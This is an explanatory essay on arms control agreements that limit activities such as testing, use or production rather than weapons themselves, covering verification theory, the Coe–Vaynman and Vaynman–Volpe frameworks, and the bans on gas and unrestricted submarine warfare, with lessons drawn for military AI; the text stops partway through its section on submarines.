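# Arms control that limits activities instead of weapons: precedents and lessons for AI

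## Limits on weapons and limits on conduct

In arms control, states accept limits, usually by agreement with their rivals, on the weapons they hold and on what their armed forces do. The theorist Hedley Bull defined it as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy". Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* quotes a fuller version of his definition, in which that policy includes the level, character, deployment and use of armaments.

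Arms control need not aim to reduce the number of weapons. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the arms race as a loop. The same forces can be used for attack or defence, so each state takes its rival's growing forces as a sign of aggressive intent and arms in reply. In a crisis, states become more tempted to strike first. Arms control is meant to weaken the loop by giving rivals a better view of each other's intentions and by ruling out some military options. Disarmament cuts or abolishes the weapons themselves, on the theory that they are the main source of the tension.

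Modern arms control began largely with limits on conduct. The Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907 wrote rules for how belligerents and neutrals should behave. After the First World War, the victors turned to limits on forces and weapons, capping the size of the German army and forbidding it certain kinds of weapon. Since 1945, negotiators have mostly dealt with one category of weapon at a time. This is probably why "arms control" now suggests two leaders signing limits on missile numbers, though such agreements are only part of the field.

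### The stages of a weapon's life

A rule can restrict a weapon at any stage, from research and testing through production, possession and deployment to use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts past agreements roughly by stage. Non-proliferation regimes such as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty apply earliest, by keeping states from acquiring the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but do not restrict the underlying technology. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but limit the weapons a state may hold in peacetime. Rules of war govern how states use weapons once fighting has started.

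Arms control can also limit testing and deployment. A test ban stops a state from trying out a design. A deployment ban, such as the Outer Space Treaty's prohibition on weapons of mass destruction in space, lets a state own the weapon but restricts where the state may put it.

Most agreements came after armed forces had fielded the weapon. *How to control*, a teaching text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, explains that states dislike giving up a technology that might turn out to favour them.

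### Three kinds of limit, and a test

An *object-based limit* restricts which things a party may have, or how many. A party breaches it by having a prohibited object or more than the permitted number. Ceilings on tanks and total bans on possession are both object-based. The rule can also define objects by a property such as range. For example, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

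An *activity-based limit* restricts activities such as testing, use, movement, production or research. A party that owns all the necessary equipment but leaves it idle complies with the limit. Of the six stages above, only possession is a condition rather than an activity, so the category is large and the limits in it have little in common.

A *purpose-based limit* makes the same thing or act lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. For example, police may use riot-control agents such as tear gas on a crowd, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use them against enemy combatants, a result CNAS call perverse. The central definition in both the biological and chemical weapons conventions is purpose-based and is known as the *general purpose criterion*.

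Purpose matters in the law largely because of *dual-use technology*, which has both civilian and military applications. Arms control used to concentrate on items designed for military use, according to Anthony's *Reflections on continuity and change in arms control*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A state can fill in a missile silo without hurting its economy, but it can't dismantle its chemical industry without doing so. Anthony concludes that eliminating dual-use items or completely denying access to them is neither feasible nor desirable, since the threat lies in their misuse. AI is an extreme case. CNAS judges a ban on all military applications of AI likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available, and sees more hope in rules on particular uses.

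One can tell which kind of limit a treaty sets by asking what an inspector would have to observe to establish a breach. This test is more reliable than the treaty's wording, because a drafter can phrase almost anything as a promise not to do something. If the inspector would have to find a thing, however it got there, the limit is object-based, even if the treaty phrases it as a promise "not to possess". If the inspector would have to observe an event or its traces, the limit is activity-based. If the inspector could see the thing, the place and the act and still not know whether there was a breach, because that depends on what the party wants the thing for, the limit is purpose-based.

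"Inspector" here means anyone who checks compliance, including people who never leave their own country. *Verification* means gathering information and using it to judge whether a party is complying. Tulliu and Schmalberger divide it into monitoring, analysis and determination. They leave it to the states themselves to determine whether a breach has occurred, so even good data can still lead to a political dispute.

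States gather the information in two main ways. *National technical means* are a state's own tools for monitoring from outside the other side's territory, such as satellites and seismometers. Treaties that rely on them usually bar the parties from interfering with them. An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a breach might occur. Routine inspections check declared sites on an agreed schedule, while challenge inspections happen at very short notice when another party or the treaty's verification body requests them.

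States have never agreed on how much verification is enough. A regime needs much more intrusive access to catch every deviation than to catch only cheating large enough to pose a threat.

### One missile under three rules

A treaty can limit nuclear-armed missiles by capping their launchers, such as silos. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers, deployed or not. Seeing one launcher can't establish a breach of the last limit, because any single launcher is lawful. An inspector has to show that there are more than 800, and so needs a total and some confidence that no launchers are missing from the count.

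Limits on missile silos are fairly easy to verify because silos are large and do not move. For the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement of 1972 (SALT I), the two sides relied on satellites and made no inspection visits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Warheads are harder to count because several can sit under one nose cone, where satellites cannot see them. Under the 1991 START I treaty, inspectors therefore visited to confirm that deployed missiles carried no more warheads than the treaty allowed. Inspectors also benefit from the fact that a breach lasts as long as the surplus weapons do, so a launcher they miss in March may still be there in September.

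A limit on weapons can also exist with less verification, or none. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next* (2026). In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never answered it before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The arrangement would still have limited the weapons themselves, with each side relying on its own satellites to monitor silos and largely on trust for warheads.

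Now suppose the treaty bans test explosions instead. The missile and its warhead are lawful, and so are a thousand more like them. Inspectors need to detect only one explosion to establish a violation. An explosion is over in an instant, but its effects travel a long way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations, which pick up seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces. It also provides for on-site inspections covering up to 1,000 square kilometres in doubtful cases. This monitoring does not reveal how many warheads a state has, but verifying a test ban does not require that information.

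Finally, suppose the state has only pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, as China has since 1964. A breach would be a nuclear attack, which nobody would need an inspector to notice, although there might be a dispute over who fired first. Inspectors could not find a breach before the attack, because the pledge allows the state to build missiles, hold exercises and even draw up a detailed plan for a first strike, as long as it doesn't carry the plan out. Any force the pledge has must therefore come from something other than verification. CNAS argues that in the heat of war, militaries hold back because they fear reprisal, not international disapproval.

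The test ban and the no-first-use pledge both limit conduct, but the test ban is easier to verify than the launcher ceiling, and the pledge is harder. Whether limits on conduct are harder to verify than limits on weapons therefore depends on the conduct and the weapons in question.

### Hard cases

A ban on placing weapons somewhere looks both object-based and activity-based. The Outer Space Treaty's limit on nuclear weapons is activity-based, because a state may own a nuclear warhead and a rocket that could lift it but may not station the warhead in orbit. In practice, checking this limit is like checking an object-based one, because inspectors would have to establish that a warhead is in orbit. The breach lasts as long as the warhead stays up, so inspectors don't need to catch the launch, but they do need to work out what is inside the satellite.

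Ceilings that apply within a region also limit both weapons and conduct. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. Inspectors counted tanks, but a tank that left the area no longer counted toward the limit, even if it wasn't scrapped.

A ban on producing a material also limits an activity. States have long discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons but have never concluded one. Such a treaty could leave existing stocks lawful, so a kilogram of plutonium would be little evidence of a violation unless inspectors could also show when it was made.

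The inspector could still catch production indirectly, by bookkeeping. The nearest working model is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For each accounting area, the agency keeps a "book inventory", the last physical count plus every recorded change since. Suppose an area held 100 kilograms in January, then received 20 and shipped out 30. Its book inventory would be 90. If inspectors find 85, material is missing, which is the discrepancy they look for when checking for diversion. If they find 95, then (measurement error aside) five kilograms came from an unrecorded source, which is the discrepancy they would look for under a production ban.

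The sums cover only plants the inspectors know about. Concern over secret nuclear work in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led the IAEA to review its system in 1993. The agency later gained wider rights to information and access to look for undeclared activity.

A freeze on numbers can be written as a limit on conduct or a limit on weapons, and the Interim Agreement, the part of *SALT I* (1972) that dealt with offensive missiles, used both forms. In Article I, the parties undertook "not to start construction" of additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, which bans an act without giving a number. Article III capped submarine missile launchers and submarines at the number already operational or under construction at signature, with allowance for replacing older ones.

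Both articles were meant to hold numbers roughly where they stood, but a breach occurs at a different point under each. A state violates Article I on the first day of digging, and an analyst needs only photographs from before and after to detect it. Under a plain ceiling on finished launchers, a half-dug silo would not count yet. SALT II, the 1979 successor, used both kinds of limit for land-based launchers. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, sets aggregate ceilings and repeats the promise not to start construction of additional fixed launchers.

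These limits are better seen as a range than as separate categories, and most substantial treaties combine several kinds. The 1997 landmine convention prohibits use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side up to fifteen launchers at test ranges and forbade both sides to develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based or space-based systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both possession and conduct, and defines chemical weapons by their purpose.

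One practical reason to combine limits on weapons with limits on conduct is that a ban on stockpiles that ignored development would let a state get to the point where it only had to produce the weapon. Alyson Bailes, in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The evolution of arms control*, sees no reason to rank any one method above the others and expects each case to need some combination.

### Older names for the distinction

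Specialists have drawn similar distinctions before. The most careful is probably in Davis (1988), *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, a RAND study for the Pentagon. Davis separates *structural* arms control, which limits the size and composition of forces, from *operational* arms control, which regulates their operations and readiness: how they train, exercise and position themselves, and where they keep their stocks.

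Structural limits are mostly object-based and operational limits mostly activity-based, but the two distinctions don't match exactly. Davis was writing about armies already in the field, so a ban on nuclear tests or on research has no obvious place in the scheme. Data exchanges and inspections count as operational, although they verify limits and don't themselves limit weapons. So do Davis's proposed ceilings on ammunition and bridging equipment near the front, even though an inspector would be counting objects.

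Limits on where forces are located are the hardest to classify. Davis treats them as operational because forces can move fairly quickly, but concedes that others consider them structural. Project Ploughshares classifies limits on deployment as structural, along with limits on development, even though development is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word.

Davis's main conclusion, that negotiators should design both sorts of limit together, still holds in the new terminology because the effect of each limit depends on the other. NATO had fewer ground forces than the Warsaw Pact and relied more on keeping them ready, so a badly designed limit on readiness could have left NATO worse off while the imbalance in numbers remained.

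The other common pair is capabilities and behaviour. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, describes arms control as "constraints on military capabilities or behavior". Capabilities cover more than objects, since training and software add to what a force can do without adding anything to count. "Behaviour" now has a narrower sense, because *behavioural arms control* usually refers to norms of responsible conduct, often informal ones, whereas an activity-based limit can equally be a binding treaty monitored by hundreds of sensors.

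Limits on behaviour are most appealing where it is hard to tell whether an object is a weapon. Ogasawara Ichiro, Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, made this case for outer space in March 2023 (*A Consequence Based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*, The Diplomat, 2023). Ogasawara argued that space objects are so often dual-use that it is hard to define a weapon in space, and that looking only at objects or technological capabilities makes threats harder to identify.

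## Why activities are usually harder to verify than objects

The usual objection to limits on activities is that nobody can check them. It rests on four premises that are true often enough to matter, although none holds for every activity and most also hold for some objects. First, an act is soon over, while an object remains to be inspected. Second, inspectors can count objects but have to interpret acts. Third, lawful and unlawful acts often involve the same people and equipment. Fourth, inspectors can settle the resulting doubts only with access that would also show them secrets.

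### Objects last and acts pass

Inspectors have more chances to find an object that stays hidden for a long time than a brief activity that leaves no trace. In a hypothetical case, a state hides a banned missile for a year. Inspectors come once a month, and each visit has an independent 10% chance of finding the missile. The chance that they miss it all twelve times is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance that they find it is about 72%. Another state carries out a banned activity for one month and leaves no trace. If the inspectors are equally good at detecting the activity, their chance of finding it is only 10%, because only one visit falls in that month.

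This difference in the odds of detection assumes that the activity leaves no trace. If it leaves traces that last another six months and are as easy to find as the activity itself, inspectors get seven chances and the probability of detection rises to about 52%. An activity so conspicuous that one look finds it 95% of the time, such as a nuclear test, is easier to catch than the missile.

The 72% figure also depends on the visits being independent. If the missile is in a building that inspectors have no right to enter, they will miss it on all twelve visits.

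The hardest object to find is probably a nuclear warhead in storage. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) points out that no treaty had ever limited warheads that were not deployed. Ifft, who served on American delegations from SALT to the test-ban talks, does not rank objects above activities. According to Ifft, the hardest things to discover are objects or activities that are small, easy to hide and undeclared. Discovery then often depends on luck or informers. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production came to light after a leak killed people nearby.

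### Counting and interpreting

Inspectors have had most of their success with counting objects. According to *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024), treaty partners have historically used inspection data to count the items a treaty covers. Ifft reports that the United States and Russia were highly confident in their counts of deployed missiles, launchers, warheads and heavy bombers. Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, and its inspectors started with the host's own figures for the site.

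Counting weapons looks simple only because negotiators agreed beforehand on what to count. START I contained 124 definitions and New START 90. Even "missile" was harder to define than many people expected. The negotiators sorted missiles into three classes, according to how armed forces maintain, store and transport them, and wrote a different definition for each.

Warheads would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a warhead, and not just radioactive material, without learning its design. One proposed solution is an "information barrier", a sealed device that measures the object, stores nothing and shows only a red or green light.

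Negotiators can define an act in advance, as they can an object. The SALT I ban on starting construction of new missile silos, for example, left analysts little to interpret. Verification is harder when a rule depends on an act's purpose. Counting can't show whether a rocket engineer is working on a space launcher or a missile.

### Lawful doubles and false alarms

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited German arms manufacture, and Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 factories. Their instructions were to separate general-use machinery from machinery meant especially for war material. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes how many of the machines could do both jobs, and how the firm Rhein-Metall managed to make artillery under the guise of railway work. The Germans also argued that they needed their factories to earn money for reparations.

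The rule limited production, but the inspectors had difficulty because the technology was dual-use, not because production is an activity. Objects can pose the same problem, since a satellite that can repair another satellite can also wreck it. The problem is more common for activities because so many of them, such as research, training and manufacturing, have close civilian counterparts, although some, such as torpedoing merchant ships, have none.

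Lawful activities that look like prohibited ones cause false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when violations are rare. Suppose that one of 1,000 similar sites is breaking a rule. A monitor flags 95% of violating sites (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. It will probably flag the violator, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 innocent sites. The share of real alarms is then 0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95), or about 2%.

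The same arithmetic applies to objects, but it is a bigger problem for limits on conduct when the lawful and unlawful versions of an act look alike, because the resemblance raises the false alarm rate. If no lawful act resembled the unlawful one and the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about half the alarms would be real.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, uses Bayes' rule to separate the strength of the evidence from what the observer believed beforehand. The strength is how likely the evidence would be if there were a violation, divided by how likely it would be if there were none. In the example this is 95/5, or 19. The odds that any given site is the violator start at 1 to 999, so one alarm raises them to 19 to 999. A second, independent alarm at the same site would raise the probability to about 27%, and a third to about 87%. But independent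 evidence is hard to get. Another satellite photograph of the same roof adds little to the first, and more informative evidence is usually inside the building.

According to O'Neill, whether a government should accuse anyone based on one such alarm depends on the stakes as well as the probability that the accusation is correct. If that probability is 2%, an accusation makes sense only if the benefit of a correct one is more than about 50 times the harm of a wrong one.

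American officials have sometimes graded verification without counting false alarms. In 1979, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described a scale on which a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence", the top grade. The monitor in the example would have earned that grade. O'Neill objects that a government could get a perfect score on this scale by declaring a violation on any evidence, however weak.

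Better monitoring doesn't always remove doubt about whether a rival has cheated. A rival who expects to be caught is less likely to cheat, so an alarm from a good system may be more likely to be false than one from a poor system. The good system is still better because it deters violations. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, Weissenberger (1991) models a state that does not know whether its partner is determined to cheat, willing to comply, or could be deterred by monitoring. He derives where the state should set its detection threshold and finds conditions under which it does best not to verify at all.

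### The price of a closer look

In the example, inspectors have to follow up about 51 alarms, and about 50 of the visits will be to innocent sites. Each visit shows the inspectors things unrelated to the rule.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between *transparency* and *security*. They reason that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it. But inspections thorough enough to reassure the rival may also help it to attack or outbuild the state it inspects.

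In their model, one state could secretly arm and its rival tries to notice. If the rival does, it can go to war or build up its own forces. Both states would save by agreeing that the first one won't arm. The agreement holds only if the first state would expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. G is how much better off a state is if it succeeds than if it is punished for cheating. S is the amount the agreement saves the two sides, and so the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the chance that the rival notices an unsuccessful attempt; in the model, everyone sees a successful one. δ is the discount factor for future payoffs and is slightly below 1.

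The formula gives the minimum τ that keeps a state honest. With invented values of k = 1, G = 50, S = 10 and δ close to 1, a state with a 10% chance of success per period stays honest if monitoring would catch at least a third of failed attempts. If its chance of success were 20% and the other values stayed the same, monitoring would have to catch at least seven-eighths.

If a rival's spies and satellites can provide the minimum transparency needed to deter cheating, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, and transparency then also has a maximum, above which the rival would learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it knows. An open deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum,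 and the states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example of how inspections can threaten a government's security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites that mattered most for verification included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, so inspections could have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

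Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought that nobody needed to inspect ship numbers, since no country could build a battleship without others hearing of it. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, would then have had reason to doubt that guarantee.

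States can sometimes redesign inspections so that they reveal less. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it asked for access to one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Ifft describes a similar practice called "managed access", in which inspectors may pick a certain number of buildings or rooms in a large complex to enter.

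Governments may turn down arms control agreements because verification would disclose military secrets. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* contains good evidence that this trade-off is real. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each side could photograph the other's territory from the air. This would have eased fears of a surprise attack, but it would also have given the American bomber force the target locations it lacked for a first strike on Soviet forces. The same chapter gives reason to suspect that governments also use verification as an excuse to avoid agreements. President Nixon told his SALT negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, and the chief American negotiator thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept.

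Coe and Vaynman rely partly on internal documents, such as a 1951 CIA report that weighed how much each side would learn from inspecting the other. Such documents are better evidence than public statements, which officials write with an audience in mind. But officials who disliked an agreement for other reasons may still have found the secrecy argument useful.

The trade-off does not always favour limits on objects. Coe and Vaynman compare two limits on activities: a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, and a ban on making weapons from it. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small-scale and quick, and a state can disguise it as testing of conventional explosives. Inspectors might have to search many military bases for it, which would expose far more secrets than inspecting the plants.

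### Vaynman and Volpe's framework

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They argue that dividing technology into dual-use and military explains little, because nearly all of it is dual-use to some degree, and they use two scales instead.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

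- physical properties, such as the guns and armour of a warship
- the development pathway, meaning whether military and civilian versions need different equipment and methods
- patterns of deployment, such as missiles in remote silos and space rockets on well-known launch pads
- the speed with which a state could convert civilian items to military use

The less distinguishable the technology, the more monitoring a rival needs. This is the *detection problem*.

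*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. High integration makes inspection more dangerous because of the *disclosure problem*. Inspectors who look at one weapon also learn about others that share its technology or stand nearby, and in a civilian factory they may learn trade secrets or how fast the state could arm in wartime.

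Combining the two scales gives four hypotheses. To test them, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They split a technology's history where its scores changed, which produced 29 episodes, and wrote a case study of each.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, best prospects (2 episodes, including long-range rockets from 1970) | Disclosure is the main problem, but manageable (16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery) |
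| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection is the main problem, but often surmountable (6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology) | "Dead zone": both problems are severe (5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites from 1970) |

Where disclosure was the main problem, states often did without inspectors, as in the naval treaties, and in other cases they restricted inspections. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the time and place of inspections, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended them after a set period. Where detection was the main problem, some states accepted close inspection. Nuclear inspectors could examine a civilian reactor closely without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. Three of the six episodes in this group produced no agreement, though Vaynman and Volpe attribute two of those failures largely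 to other causes.

Long-range rockets are the most useful case because space launchers and missiles were hard to tell apart at first and became easier to distinguish. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites, but US intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and facilities. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the two kinds of rocket differed more. Space launchers had become larger and still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while the military had moved its missiles into silos. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence distinguished them easily, and American negotiators stopped demanding inspections in the SALT talks.

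Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side monitor the other without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate pointed to differences in the rockets, not to better cameras. The two accounts are compatible, because analysts needed both visible differences between the weapons and photographs that showed them. The case shows that a change in technology can make a limit verifiable without any change to the rule.

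In the dead zone, states would need close inspections to tell lawful from unlawful uses, and those inspections would reveal too much. Of the five technologies in this zone, Vaynman and Volpe count an agreement only for biotechnology. That agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, and they consider its verification problems serious enough to support their theory. Several rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement.

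The study codes technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe chose not to sort agreements by type, because scholars have no accepted set of types and any set would favour some explanations over others. A ban on use and a ceiling on numbers can fall under the same technology, so the data can't show whether limits on conduct are harder to verify than limits on objects.

The list also leaves out components, means of production, and technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of these would score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that including them would have inflated the support for the theory, since states have had little reason to limit them. Leaving them out is sensible, but they also describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast that controls on military AI will fail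 extends the theory to a kind of case that their data exclude.

Some of the scores are also debatable. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as the work of specialised units with narrow missions, but they score chemistry as low in integration and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The dead zone has only five episodes, so moving one makes a difference.

Finally, the study holds politics constant to isolate the effect of technology, so it cannot show how much leaders, alliances or the balance of power contributed to any success or failure. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

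### Regulating conduct in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. The monitoring state would watch for the effects of an act, so it would not need to inspect its rival's laboratories and stores or tell military devices from civilian ones. States did something similar with poison gas in 1925, when they banned the activity that others could most easily observe, its use in war.

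This argument is nearly the opposite of the one at the start of the section, but both can be right because they concern different activities. Using a weapon often has visible effects, while research, training and production often have none outside the building and involve the same ambiguous equipment as possession. Inspectors enforcing a ban on developing armed drones would visit the same factory, and have the same doubts, as if the ban were on owning them. Limiting activities instead of weapons therefore avoids this problem mainly for late-stage conduct, such as use.

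It also has a drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge. As with a no-first-use pledge, states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be good enough for harassment of a satellite, but it is much less reassuring for an attack that could decide a war on the first day.

In *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences expects future negotiators to use both approaches. Negotiators would restrain capabilities that threaten nuclear deterrents where monitoring is good enough, and agree on behaviours to avoid to keep crises from escalating.

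Another way to remove the ambiguity is to also ban the lawful activity that resembles the prohibited one. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in theory have stopped making all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a tractor plant from a tank plant, and spies might have been enough to check compliance. But the powers would have lost the civilian use of motor vehicles. Such a loss is likely to be large for anything in the dead zone, where technologies usually have many civilian uses.

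## Bans on use: gas, submarines and aerial bombing

A ban on use lets states build, buy and store a weapon but not use it. As with a no-first-use pledge, a breach is usually obvious, but only after the damage is done. By then the victim is at war and has few peaceful ways left to punish the violator. For example, it can't threaten to break off relations with a country it is already fighting. Its main remaining sanction is to retaliate in kind.

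A state that wants its enemy to respect the ban therefore has a reason to keep the banned weapon. Suppose that a state would gain g by using the weapon first, that the enemy would retaliate with probability p, and that retaliation would do the state harm c. The state then benefits from first use only if g > pc. A treaty can make clear which act will bring retaliation, but it can't create the threat. The threat is weak if the victim has nothing to retaliate with, because p is then close to zero. It may also fail if the weapon could win the war, because g is then very large.

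### Gas

The first modern ban on gas, a declaration made at The Hague in 1899, forbade projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. That was technically correct, but CNAS points out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, and they had not worked. The British released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead. It had little effect on the outcome, partly because it killed few troops who had protective gear.

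In 1922, the five main victors signed a treaty that banned gas and restricted submarines, but France never ratified it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban on gas and extended it to bacteriological weapons. It also covers "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which closed the canister loophole. The Protocol does not prohibit making or storing gas, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. States did not ban possession until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

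Many states ratified the protocol with reservations. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if an enemy used gas first. The protocol thus became a mutual promise against first use, and each state relied on its own stockpile to deter the others from breaking it. Japan and the United States signed but did not ratify until 1970 and 1975, respectively.

Italy ratified the ban in 1928 and broke it within a decade. Ethiopia joined in 1935, the year Italy invaded. From that December, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. Better verification would have changed little, since Red Cross doctors treated the burns and Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in person. Italy tried to justify the gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. The League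 had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted them in July 1936.

In the Second World War, by contrast, the main powers fighting in Europe hardly used gas in battle, although Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. CNAS records a few isolated incidents in Poland, which may have been unauthorised or accidental, and small-scale Japanese use against China, which had no chemical weapons. Moral objections can't explain Germany's restraint, since its government was murdering people in gas chambers. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan.

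### Submarines

The rules for submarines came from *prize law*, an older body of law written for surface ships. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship and let it surrender. If a search turned up contraband, the captors could seize the cargo or the ship. They could sometimes sink the ship, but only after providing for the safety of the crew. In effect, the law allowed attacks on supplies but treated merchant sailors as noncombatants.

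A submarine could hardly obey this law. It depended on stealth and was extremely vulnerable on the surface, so a captain who gave a warning gave up the vessel's only advantage. It also had no room for another ship's crew. Russia had proposed banning submarines altogether in 1899, but delegates voted the idea down. At the time, many of them expected submarines to be useful only for coastal defence.

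German submarines nevertheless mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. The few times they attacked a merchant ship, they fired a warning shot, searched the ship and saw to the crew's safety before sinking it. Then each side made compliance harder for the other. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area in November 1914, in effect blockading Germany. In February 1915, Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning.

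Britain had also armed its merchant ships. The British ambassador assured the United States that these ships would never fire unless fired upon, but their instructions, which CNAS quotes, allowed crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. A German captain who surfaced to give the warning required by law therefore risked being shot at by the merchant ship.

The United States proposed that neither side attack merchant ships except to enforce the right of visit and search. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, arguing among other things that submarines could not effectively comply. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests brought some intermittent restraint until January 1917, when Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of breaking the stalemate.

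The naval powers wrote much the same rule into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and repeated it in a separate protocol in 1936, which Germany also joined. Submarines, like other warships, could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and near land or another ship. The rule did not protect ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

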